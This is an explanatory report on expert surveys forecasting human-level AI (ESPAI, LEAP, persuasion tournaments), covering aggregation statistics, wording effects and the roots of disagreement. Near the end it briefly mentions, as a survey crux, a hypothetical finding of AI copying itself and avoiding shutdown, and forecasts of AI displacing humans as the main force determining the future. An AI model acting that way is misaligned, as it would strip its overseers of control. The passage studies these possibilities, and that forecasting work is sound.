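Adamczewski's preferred analysis differs from the original in several ways. He uses the median instead of the mean, and his flexible curves instead of gamma curves. He also uses the equally weighted combination of HLMI and FAOL described earlier, rather than two separate forecasts. These are the results, alongside the dates he obtained with the original method:

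| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His 50% date for full automation of labor is six years earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published, a small difference for a date so far away.

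Combining the two milestones moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073, as expected after adding many later forecasts. Surprisingly, the 80% date is seven years earlier than for HLMI alone, even though answers about FAOL now get half the weight. This is probably because using the median keeps very late forecasts from lowering the upper part of the curve.

The same answers to the 2023 survey can therefore give "20% by 2031" or "20% by 2048", and a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2116. Adamczewski has high confidence that flexible curves are an improvement, but they make almost no difference to the results. Using the median makes a large difference, and he rates his confidence in that choice as "very low". He chose it mainly for convenience, because taking the median of people's probabilities for a given year gives the same curve as taking the median of their years for a given probability.

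He argues for combining the milestones because of how people use the survey. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 results, seven reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that when a survey publishes both dates, people usually report only the earlier one. The drawback of combining them is that the resulting date doesn't correspond to any question the respondents answered.

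He also recommends against quoting a single year. If there is room for only one sentence, he suggests giving 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts consider full automation "most likely to become feasible". That is better than a single date, but "most likely" is rather strong, because the range runs from the 20% point to the 80% point of the forecast, which leaves a 40% chance that full automation falls outside it.

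### Why a narrow band can surround a wide disagreement

The shaded band around the averaged curve in the published ESPAI charts is the 95% confidence interval mentioned earlier. To calculate it, the analyst uses bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the actual respondents, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average curve each time. The band shows where 95% of those averages fall. This indicates how different the average might have been if chance had brought in a slightly different set of respondents.

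A rough calculation shows how little this has to do with agreement. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual answers divided by the square root of their number. For HLMI within 20 years, the raw answers suggest a standard deviation of about 35 percentage points. With the 1,714 people who answered on HLMI in 2023, the standard error is

$$\frac{35}{\sqrt{1714}} \approx 0.85 \text{ percentage points}$$

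and a 95% band extends about 1.7 points either side of the average. With the 461 people who answered in 2022, the same disagreement would give a band of about 3.2 points either side. So the band could shrink by almost half between the two rounds even if researchers disagreed exactly as much as before. With 100,000 respondents it would be a hairline, and the individual answers would still be 35 points apart.

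The band covers uncertainty about the average that comes from chance in who responded, but not uncertainty from question wording or from the possibility that people who declined to answer hold systematically different views.

Grace and colleagues state clearly what their band measures, and they plot a random selection of individual curves alongside it. These faint lines show that people disagree, but they don't show where most respondents lie. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of the individual curves, so his chart shows a range of 1% to 60% for 2048 around his median of 20%.

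### Splitting the spread in two

The formula given earlier splits the total variance into the average of the individual variances, which is people's own uncertainty, and the variance of the individual means, which is disagreement. It holds for any linear pool, and the proof is short. An averaged curve describes what happens if one picks a respondent at random and then draws an arrival date $T$ from that person's forecast. Let $\mu_i$ be the mean of person $i$'s forecast, $\sigma_i^2$ its variance, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the means. The distance from the drawn date to the group's mean has two parts:

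$$T - \bar\mu = (T - \mu_i) + (\mu_i - \bar\mu)$$

The part $T - \mu_i$ is how far the date falls from that person's own expectation, and $\mu_i - \bar\mu$ is how far their expectation lies from the group's. To get the variance, square both sides and average over all the dates that person $i$ considers possible:

$$E\big[(T-\bar\mu)^2\big] = \sigma_i^2 + 2(\mu_i - \bar\mu)\,E[T-\mu_i] + (\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

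The middle term is zero because deviations from a person's own mean average to zero. This leaves $\sigma_i^2 + (\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2$ for each person, and averaging over everyone gives the formula.

Ana, Ben and Carla's forecasts have means of 10, 20 and 60 years and standard deviations of 5, 10 and 20 years. Their variances are 25, 100 and 400, which average 175. The means average 30 years and differ from that average by 20, 10 and 30 years. The squares of these differences are 400, 100 and 900, which average 467. The total variance is 175 + 467 = 642, of which 467, or 73%, comes from disagreement.

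One person can change a percentage like this a lot, because squaring gives great weight to whoever is furthest away. Without Carla, the average individual variance would be 62.5 and the variance of the means 25, so disagreement would make up 29% of the total instead of 73%. If she answered "never", recorded as 100,000,000 years, the other two people's answers would have almost no effect on the result.

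The result also depends on the assumed shape of each forecast. Suppose Carla's answers fit a longer-tailed curve equally well, with the same mean but a standard deviation of 40 years instead of 20. Her variance would rise from 400 to 1,600, and the share due to disagreement would fall from 73% to 45%, even though nobody had changed an answer.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

Murphy and colleagues used this formula for the LEAP result given earlier, which covers the panel's first three waves. Individual experts' own uncertainty made up 49% of the variance, and disagreement between experts made up the other 51%.

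The institute turned each panelist's 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles into a full curve. It used gamma curves for quantities with a limit on only one side, such as investment in dollars, and beta curves for quantities with a limit at both ends, such as percentages. It then pooled the curves with a weighted average.

The main weakness is that half of each expert's probability lies below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, where they gave no numbers. The fitted curve fills in those regions, and as Carla's case shows, the split can depend heavily on them. Murphy and colleagues warn that the results may be less reliable there.

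Experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030. The middle half of their pooled forecast runs from 7.3% to 34.6%. This is wider than the middle half of the experts' median forecasts, 9% to 30%, because the pooled forecast also includes each expert's own uncertainty.

The overall figure of 51% is an average across questions on which disagreement accounts for different proportions of the variance in forecasts. For work hours, the proportion rises from 35% in forecasts for 2025 to 47% in those for 2030. For drugs discovered with AI, it falls from 59% for 2027 to 52% for 2040. The proportion also differs between experts and the public. In forecasts of the share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars in 2030, disagreement accounts for 47% of the variance among experts and 66% among members of the public.

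None of these questions was about the date of human-level AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked about in the eighth wave. An even split between uncertainty and disagreement is therefore only a reasonable first guess for AI timelines.

Economic forecasts give a very different result. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and AI specialists how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. They also asked for forecasts of economic growth, both overall and under each scenario. This allowed them to split the variance further and separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about what it will do to the economy. For the economists' forecasts of annual US growth in 2030, the variance divides as follows:

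| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Differences between the scenarios | 5.2% |

The last row combines each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen with disagreement over how likely each one is. Even if that whole row were disagreement, the total due to disagreement would be 21.3%, well under half of LEAP's 51%. The true figure is probably close to 16%. Among all the experts in the study, including the AI specialists, disagreement over the scenarios' likelihood accounts for just 0.4% of the variance.

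Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty rather than from disagreement between them. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% in 2030, with a 10th percentile of 1% and a 90th percentile of 4%, while the middle half of the central forecasts ran only from 2% to 3%. The central forecasts are close together because economists can start from a long record of past growth, and most of what could push growth up or down in a single year has nothing to do with AI. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median economist expected growth of only 3.3%. Researchers who forecast HLMI have no similar record of past events to keep their central estimates close together.

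Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about the economic effects of highly capable AI, rather than about the pace of progress. The growth forecasts for 2030 support the claim about pace better than the claim about economic effects. About two thirds of the 16.1% that comes from disagreement within scenarios arises in the slow and moderate scenarios, where AI is less capable. Those scenarios count for more because the economists think they are more likely, but much of the disagreement is still about growth in a fairly ordinary economy.

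The comparison with LEAP is also imperfect because the methods differ. Forecasters in the growth study gave 10th and 90th percentiles, which reveal more of each person's range, and the study fitted normal distributions, which are symmetrical bell curves. But the choice of question can change the result just as much within a single study. Among the AI specialists, disagreement within scenarios made up 14% of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2030, but 62% in forecasts of the share of adults who would be working or looking for work in 2050.

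## How much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions

Researchers can seem to disagree about when human-level AI will arrive only because they answered different questions. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) can be used to check this because it randomly assigns each respondent a wording. The groups should therefore hold much the same mix of opinions, so if one group gives far later dates, the wording must have caused the gap.

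Chance can still produce small gaps in a survey of this size, but not large ones. In 2023, Grace and colleagues compared respondents from the two conferences they had surveyed in 2022 with respondents from the four venues they had added. Under the same wording, the two groups' 50% dates were about three months apart for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about six years apart for full automation of labor (FAOL).

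### Every task or every occupation

Changing the milestone from HLMI to FAOL has a much larger effect, and it has appeared in every round with published results:

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The order of the dates is as strange as the size of the gap. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one very complicated task. Machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so HLMI should arrive at the same time as FAOL or later, yet the forecasts put it decades earlier.

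Random assignment shows that the wording caused this gap, but not which part of the wording. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why it did. Their published paper mentions two possible causes: only the HLMI group saw the clause about no major disruption to science, and the FAOL group first answered questions about single jobs. In the January 2024 preprint, they also suggested, from their experience of testing the questions, that respondents may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks, or may read FAOL as a question about adoption.

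The disruption clause probably explains little. The averaged forecast for FAOL reaches 20% only in 2051, so it is below 20% in 2047, when the forecast for HLMI reaches 50%. Suppose that the two milestones are really the same event, and that FAOL respondents see a probability $d$ of a disruption that would prevent it before 2047. Their forecast for 2047 would then be

$$0.5 \times (1 - d) < 0.2, \quad \text{so} \quad d > 0.6$$

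The respondents would have to think, unprompted, that a disaster for science was more likely than not within 24 years. That is hard to believe, because they had just answered questions about truck drivers and shop assistants.

Physical work as an explanation doesn't fit the other answers well either. Of the four jobs it considered, the FAOL group expected AI researcher to become automatable last, later than surgeon and later than the other group's date for HLMI, though AI research involves almost no manual work. Respondents also named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. The largest category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Some people may have been naming their own profession, but few seem to have been thinking of manual jobs. The 50% date for installing the wiring in a new house, one of the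 most physical tasks in the survey, was 17 years away, seven years before the date for HLMI.

People may more easily have misread FAOL as a question about adoption, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy without workers. But the same group expected truck driving to be automatable by about 2035. Regulators, unions and customers would presumably keep some human drivers on the road after that, so most respondents probably had feasibility in mind when they answered about truck driving. The survey doesn't rule out that they changed their interpretation a few questions later.

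The earlier questions are a more promising explanation. Just before the FAOL question, respondents named one of the last jobs to be automated and estimated when that would happen. To be consistent, they then had to give a date for FAOL at least as late. The HLMI group didn't have to look for the hardest task. Between 2022 and 2023, in the fixed-probabilities format, the typical date moved about 32 years earlier for the last job and about 38 years earlier for FAOL, but only 12 years earlier for HLMI. We'd expect this if people base their FAOL answer on the hardest job they can think of, although distant dates can also move further.

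Still, this can't be the whole explanation, because the group gave a date for AI researchers before anyone asked them to think of a hardest job, and that date was already later than the one for HLMI. Just picturing a real job seems enough to make people give a later date. They may think of a "task" as something short and well specified, like translating a page, while they think of an occupation as including judgement, responsibility and dealing with the unexpected. If so, the two groups were imagining different milestones, and the HLMI group's was easier than the one the definition describes.

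Grace and colleagues also asked about timing indirectly, by asking respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the progress needed to reach human-level performance had happened in that time. At a constant pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years forecast for HLMI than to the 93 forecast for FAOL. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because machines could match people in half of all research areas long before they could do everything.

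A survey could separate these explanations by asking a random half of respondents the questions about jobs before the HLMI question, or by asking the same people about both milestones.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

The question format also changes the answers. The averaged forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among the 875 people who gave years for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among the 837 who gave probabilities for fixed years. Both groups read the same definition, so this gap can't come from different ideas of what HLMI means.

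Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both formats equal weight. The headline date of 2047, which is 24 years after the survey, is therefore a compromise between two dates 17 years apart.

The individual answers show the same effect. The median respondent gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years in one format and 40 in the other. Adamczewski points out that an even chance of automating retail sales by 2043 was the median view in the fixed-years format but a late forecast, at the 85th percentile, in the fixed-probabilities format. The effect is sometimes smaller. For a 10% chance of FAOL, the medians were 40 and 50 years.

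One possible reason is that people without a firm view enter round numbers that look sensible. The median answers about HLMI look moderate in both question formats, but they describe quite different forecasts.

### What remains when everyone sees the same words

Wording can't explain all of the spread. Among people who saw the same question about an even chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers spanned a factor of about seven. That is larger than the effect of switching to the other format, which doubles the median, or to FAOL, which multiplies it by 3.5.

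The variance formula from the previous sections gives a rough idea of how much each source contributes, if we apply it to groups of respondents instead of individual forecasts. Take the logarithms of the answers, because the answers are closer to symmetric as ratios, and imagine a pool with equal numbers of HLMI and FAOL respondents, all giving the year of an even chance. The medians are 20 and 70 years. Their natural logarithms are 1.25 apart, so each is about 0.63 from the midpoint, which gives a variance between the two groups of 0.39. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the middle 70% of answers implies a variance of about 0.90 within the HLMI group and 1.23 within the FAOL group, or 1.07 on average. The share that comes from the milestone's wording is then

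$$\frac{0.39}{0.39 + 1.07} \approx 27\%$$

The same calculation for the two formats of the HLMI question, with medians of 20 and 40 years, gives about 12%. This assumes that answers vary as much in the fixed-years format as in the other. Together, the two wording effects account for about a third of the variance. Asking everyone the same question in the same format would remove that third, but the standard deviation would fall by less than a fifth. These figures are approximate and ignore the most extreme answers. Including them would probably make the share due to wording smaller.

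Only part of the remaining two thirds is disagreement about AI. Random assignment reveals an effect of wording only when the wording shifts a whole group's answers in one direction. If half the HLMI respondents imagine robots doing physical work and the other half imagine only software, their answers will differ even if they agree about AI progress, and this difference will appear in the survey as ordinary spread. Respondents are less likely to misunderstand a question about a familiar job like retail sales, but their answers about that job still varied widely.

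### Opinions formed on the spot

Many respondents may also have no settled opinion. A researcher might write 15 years on Monday and 40 on Thursday, depending on what they had just read, and ESPAI would record only the answer they gave on the day they took the survey. Thousands of such people would produce a wide spread even if they all had the same vague sense that HLMI was a few decades away.

Adamczewski acknowledges that, because answers depend so much on the wording, purists might prefer to call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree. He combines the answers anyway, arguing that a usable result requires it.

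Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from a 2023 study, led by Ezra Karger, of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. College graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, gives the figures for human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of rare events such as being struck by lightning.

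Nobody who firmly believed the first number would give the second, so most of these people must have worked out an answer when asked, using the scale they were given. People tend to enter whole numbers in a percentage box, and even 1% is 150,000 times as large as 1 in 15 million.

AI researchers' forecasts of dates are probably more stable than the graduates' estimates. Most of the graduates had little experience with tiny probabilities, and the examples strongly hinted at which numbers to consider. In a discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on the study's experts, who mostly had views on the subject already, and on its superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. In ESPAI, the median moved by a factor of two to four, not hundreds of thousands. But many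 ESPAI respondents may not have had a view already, since few had thought a great deal about the question.

The two sets of venues could match closely even if the answers were passing guesses, because guesses would also average out in large groups. But in all three rounds from 2016 to 2023, researchers who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. This difference would be unlikely to keep appearing if everyone were guessing at random, so some of the spread probably reflects lasting differences between people. Measuring how much would require asking the same researchers again after a few weeks, before there was much news to change their minds.

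### A share of panelists is not a probability

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has also had a dispute about wording, in which the researchers who ran the survey confused the share of panelists who would choose a scenario with the probability of that scenario. In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for what had happened by then. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported that experts saw a 23% chance of it.

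In November 2025, Bouchard objected that a forecast of how people will vote is not a probability. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote could have a 70% or 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose the slow scenario should write 30%, however confident they are in that figure.

titotal, who writes under that name on the Effective Altruism Forum, worked through the consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). Here is a version of the argument with simple numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose that scenario if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expected share of the panel is

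$$0.23 \times 0.90 + 0.77 \times 0.20 \approx 36\%$$

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so this expert would get the best expected score by writing 36%. An expert with the same view of the panel who wrote 23%, the published average, would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If an expert who trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct wrote 23%, that would be their actual probability of rapid progress.

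Probably few panelists did this calculation. The question, with its scenarios, took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster later said he had misread it. Some panelists likely gave their own probability of rapid progress and others predicted a vote. Two people with the same beliefs could therefore have given different answers to the same question, which would look like disagreement in the results.

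The institute asked in this way so that it could score the forecasts and reward accuracy. In 2030, people may disagree about which scenario came true, but the panel's votes will be easy to count. Karger also argued that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that the problem affected only one of 18 questions, but considered that question one of the few about AI progress in general.

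By 2 December 2025, the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but we still can't tell from it how each panelist understood the question. titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, and separately asking questions that the institute can score about the panel's votes. The question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in LEAP's eighth wave partly avoids the problem by asking for a probability. But it concerns agreement among the panel, so the answers still depend on how much each panelist trusts the others to recognise AGI.

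## What researchers with early and late dates believe differently

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from disagreement about AI itself, and the written explanations in LEAP are a good record of it. Murphy and colleagues quote two experts from the first wave. One thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no grounds for expecting rapid progress over the next five. The other looked back over almost the same period, called the progress "qualitatively immense", and thought that highly autonomous systems could follow. The two experts probably knew much the same facts but drew opposite conclusions.

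### What benchmark scores are worth

People with early dates often extrapolate from the fast rise in AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare systems. Many also cite a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which AI agents fail half the time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, this "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

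Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. One researcher at a leading AI company thought five more doublings might bring the time horizon to 40 hours, a full working week. At seven months per doubling, that would take just under three years.

People with late dates reply that benchmark tasks are tidier than real jobs. RE-Bench, for example, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that these problems give clear feedback and seldom require doing several things at once, and that real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system could do well on RE-Bench and still be unable to do a researcher's job. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI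 tools but believed they had been 20% faster. Those tools are now out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

The forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Lifland co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, and at one point in their debate his median date for AGI was around 2031. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, their crucial disagreement is over what gains on benchmarks show, rather than how fast those gains will come. Lifland treats them as a sign that AGI is near, while Erdil thinks they are a much poorer guide.

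Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for every benchmark until 2030 and still predict dates for AGI that are twenty years apart. Benchmark scores before 2030 would therefore not help show which of them is right.

Epoch AI analyzed responses from 421 participants in the AI Digest's 2025 survey. Those who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even the later group mostly gave early dates by ESPAI's standards, since 90% of all participants expected HLMI by 2040.

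### AI that does AI research

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, they could help build better systems, which would do research even faster. Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 described a similar path, from coding assistants to systems that make discoveries on their own. They disagreed about what would happen next.

Much depends on the work that AI can't speed up. If AI does a share $s$ of the research $a$ times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

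$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/a}$$

Suppose that 20 years of research at today's pace remain before HLMI, and that AI does its share of the work ten times as fast. If that share is 95%, the remaining research takes 2.9 years. If it is 50%, the research takes 11 years, because the half that AI can't speed up still takes 10. Two researchers who agree on how much work remains and how fast AI is could therefore differ almost fourfold in how long they expect HLMI to take, if they disagree about the share of the work AI can do.

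Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power, which could stay scarce. If experiments have to wait for chips, adding AI researchers mostly makes the queue longer. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected deciding to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. A PhD student argued that a few ideas are extremely valuable and most are mediocre, while models tend to learn what is typical. A company researcher was more optimistic, and expected human time to stop limiting research once models could evaluate their own answers well enough.

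Only two interviewees clearly rejected the possibility of AI improving itself in this way, although 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, so most of the disagreement is about how strong the effect will be. An early date also doesn't depend on explosive growth, because someone can expect AGI soon and gradual progress afterwards.

### Chips, data, electricity and robots

Since 2010, developers have increased the computing power behind leading AI models four- to sixfold each year. People who give early dates tend to expect this growth to continue. Some who expect slower progress doubt that the electricity supply can keep up, and one LEAP expert called energy "the chief bottleneck to AI progress".

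In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), panelists forecast how much US electricity AI would use. Those with high forecasts cited competition between companies and between countries, and the money companies had committed to data centres. Those with low forecasts often stressed the difficulty of getting enough chips, permits, cooling water and transmission lines.

However, a low forecast of electricity use doesn't always mean that a panelist expects little progress in AI. Some panelists gave low figures because they expected more efficient chips and algorithms, which would bring human-level AI closer. Others expected the same efficiency gains but thought developers would use the savings to train and run more AI, so consumption would rise anyway.

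Developers could also run short of text to train on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an estimate that language models will use up the supply of high-quality, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Some researchers expect AI-generated text to fill the gap, but others doubt it can do so fully. Five of Field and colleagues' interviewees mentioned data as a limit.

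Robots matter for HLMI and FAOL, which include physical work, but not for AGI as LEAP defines it. Experts already disagree about one kind of robot, the driverless taxi. LEAP experts who expected many of them by 2030 noted that the robotaxi company Waymo was more than doubling every year, and that more driving would yield more data for improving safety. Those who expected few argued that engineers had to adapt the technology to each region, down to individual intersections. The middle half of the experts' central forecasts for the driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 ranged from 10% to 40%.

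### Whether current methods are missing something

Some researchers doubt that today's methods can produce human-level AI, however many chips and however much data developers use. Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that language models, which generate text piece by piece, lack an internal model of the world and the ability to plan. Other researchers point to scaling laws, the finding that models' errors fall predictably as developers add computing power and data. These laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and the resulting models have become competent in fields as different as medicine and programming. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, but they disagree about whether the improvement will extend to unfamiliar kinds of problem.

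Researchers can doubt current methods without giving a late date. In 2024, LeCun said that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer. A decade from then is 2034, well before the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047. His forecast depends on what he thinks of language models and on how soon he expects researchers to find something better.

In LEAP's second wave, panelists disagreed about whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. Those who thought it unlikely often said that current models couldn't make the necessary "deep conceptual breakthroughs". Those who thought it likely pointed to AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems. They also noted that mathematics suits AI because answers can be checked. A sceptic could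 accept all of this and still doubt that success in mathematics will carry over to work whose results are hard to check.

In one version of the sceptical view, current AI also can't invent the methods that would replace it, so people will have to. Anyone who believes this will expect little from automated AI research too. Beliefs about these questions are therefore correlated, which pushes dates further apart. If each researcher's answers to four yes-or-no questions were independent of one another, with even odds on each, only one in eight researchers would give answers that all favoured an early date or all favoured a late one. If the answers always went together, every researcher would.

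People can also agree on a number for incompatible reasons, which a table of forecasts would not show. In LEAP's fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the value of the top AI companies to rise from $14.2 million per employee to $20 million by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that panelists explained trends like this in very different ways. Some saw high valuations as a bubble, and others expected AI agents to let companies earn far more without hiring.

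### How little people's backgrounds explain

Profession does not appear to explain much of the difference between early and late dates. Murphy and colleagues compared LEAP's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy specialists in pairs on 68 forecasts related to AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is small, and the comparisons are not independent because the same people answered many of the questions. The results don't support the stereotype of sceptical economists and enthusiastic industry staff, though the groups may be too small to reveal modest differences.

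Field and colleagues did find a divide between researchers at leading AI companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, and academics, who were more likely to see major obstacles. Their evidence is much weaker than LEAP's because only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, and ten of those 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations.

The interviewees offered several explanations for the divide. One former company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. A PhD student said that academics who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others noted that believers often leave universities for AI companies, and that these companies have a financial incentive to exaggerate. Only the first explanation is a reason to give the company researchers'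 forecasts more weight.

Forecasts differ more clearly by the region where respondents studied. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected it in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. The reason is unclear. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there tend to think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, though the survey would suggest otherwise.

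Even these gaps leave most of the disagreement unexplained. Suppose half the 2023 respondents had a median of 15 years and the other half a median of 26. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the medians are 0.55 apart, so the variance between the two groups is about 0.08. The total variance of the HLMI answers was about 0.90, so the region where respondents studied would account for roughly 8% of it. A gap as large as the one in 2016 would account for about a fifth.

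Differences between groups can also reverse. In LEAP's first three waves, when superforecasters and experts differed significantly, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that, assuming the panel agrees this century that AGI exists, the median superforecaster expected it to agree by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. Three years is a small difference, given that experts typically put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25% chance on 2065 or later.

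### What months of argument changed

If early and late forecasters disagreed only because they had different information, sharing it should bring their forecasts closer together. The institute tested this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They discussed their forecasts in teams, and the organisers rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

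The superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk at the end of the tournament. Hadshar, who wrote an account of the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, reports that they were further apart on AI than on any other subject. One question asked when an AI system would pass a set of tests that included a two-hour conversation with judges trying to tell it from a human. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median expert said 2046. The 90% ranges were 2035 to 2120 for the superforecasters and 2029 to 2097 for the experts, so the 14-year gap between the medians was small compared with the uncertainty within each group.

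In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with 22 people who strongly disagreed about the danger from AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists, and 11 "skeptics", nine of whom were superforecasters. For eight weeks the participants read background material and debated online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

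At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 at 25%, and the median skeptic put it at 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

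Both groups thought human-level AI was likely by 2100. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed far more about what would follow. When the institute asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. So they differed widely on how long AI would take to go from matching people to far surpassing them, and on how much power it would then have.

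Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning whether this had happened would narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the sides by only about 1.2 points.

There is a mathematical reason why such events are hard to find. Take some figures that Rosenberg and colleagues use to illustrate informative questions, and suppose they all concern the same event. A concerned participant starts at 25% and a skeptic at 1%, and both give the event a 20% chance. If it happens, they move to 6.2% and 3.4%, leaving a gap of 2.8 points. If it doesn't, they move to 29.7% and 0.4%, and the gap grows to 29.3 points. The average gap they should expect is

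$$0.2 \times 2.8 + 0.8 \times 29.3 \approx 24 \text{ points}$$

which is where they started. The event could bring them much closer, but it is more likely to push them slightly further apart. For them to expect convergence on average, they would have to disagree about how likely the event is. The search for such events therefore yielded little partly because the two sides' long-term disagreement did not rest on different forecasts for the next few years.

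### Different starting points

A more promising explanation is that people compare AI with different things. In the 2023 project, the skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. One team in the 2022 tournament attributed its disagreement about dates to some members projecting from very recent trends and others taking "the long view" of some 75 years of overoptimistic predictions about AI.

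This choice of comparison, or reference class, can matter more than any single fact. Laplace's rule of succession is an old formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If an event has failed to occur in $n$ years, the rule gives the probability that it will occur in the next $m$ years as

$$1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone in 2022 who counted 75 years of AI research without AGI would get a 27% chance of AGI by 2050. Someone who counted only the ten years since the rise of deep learning would get 72%. The rule is too crude for a serious forecast, but two people who accept the same history and formula can still reach very different estimates. They disagree about which years are relevant, and neither can settle that by pointing out a fact the other missed.

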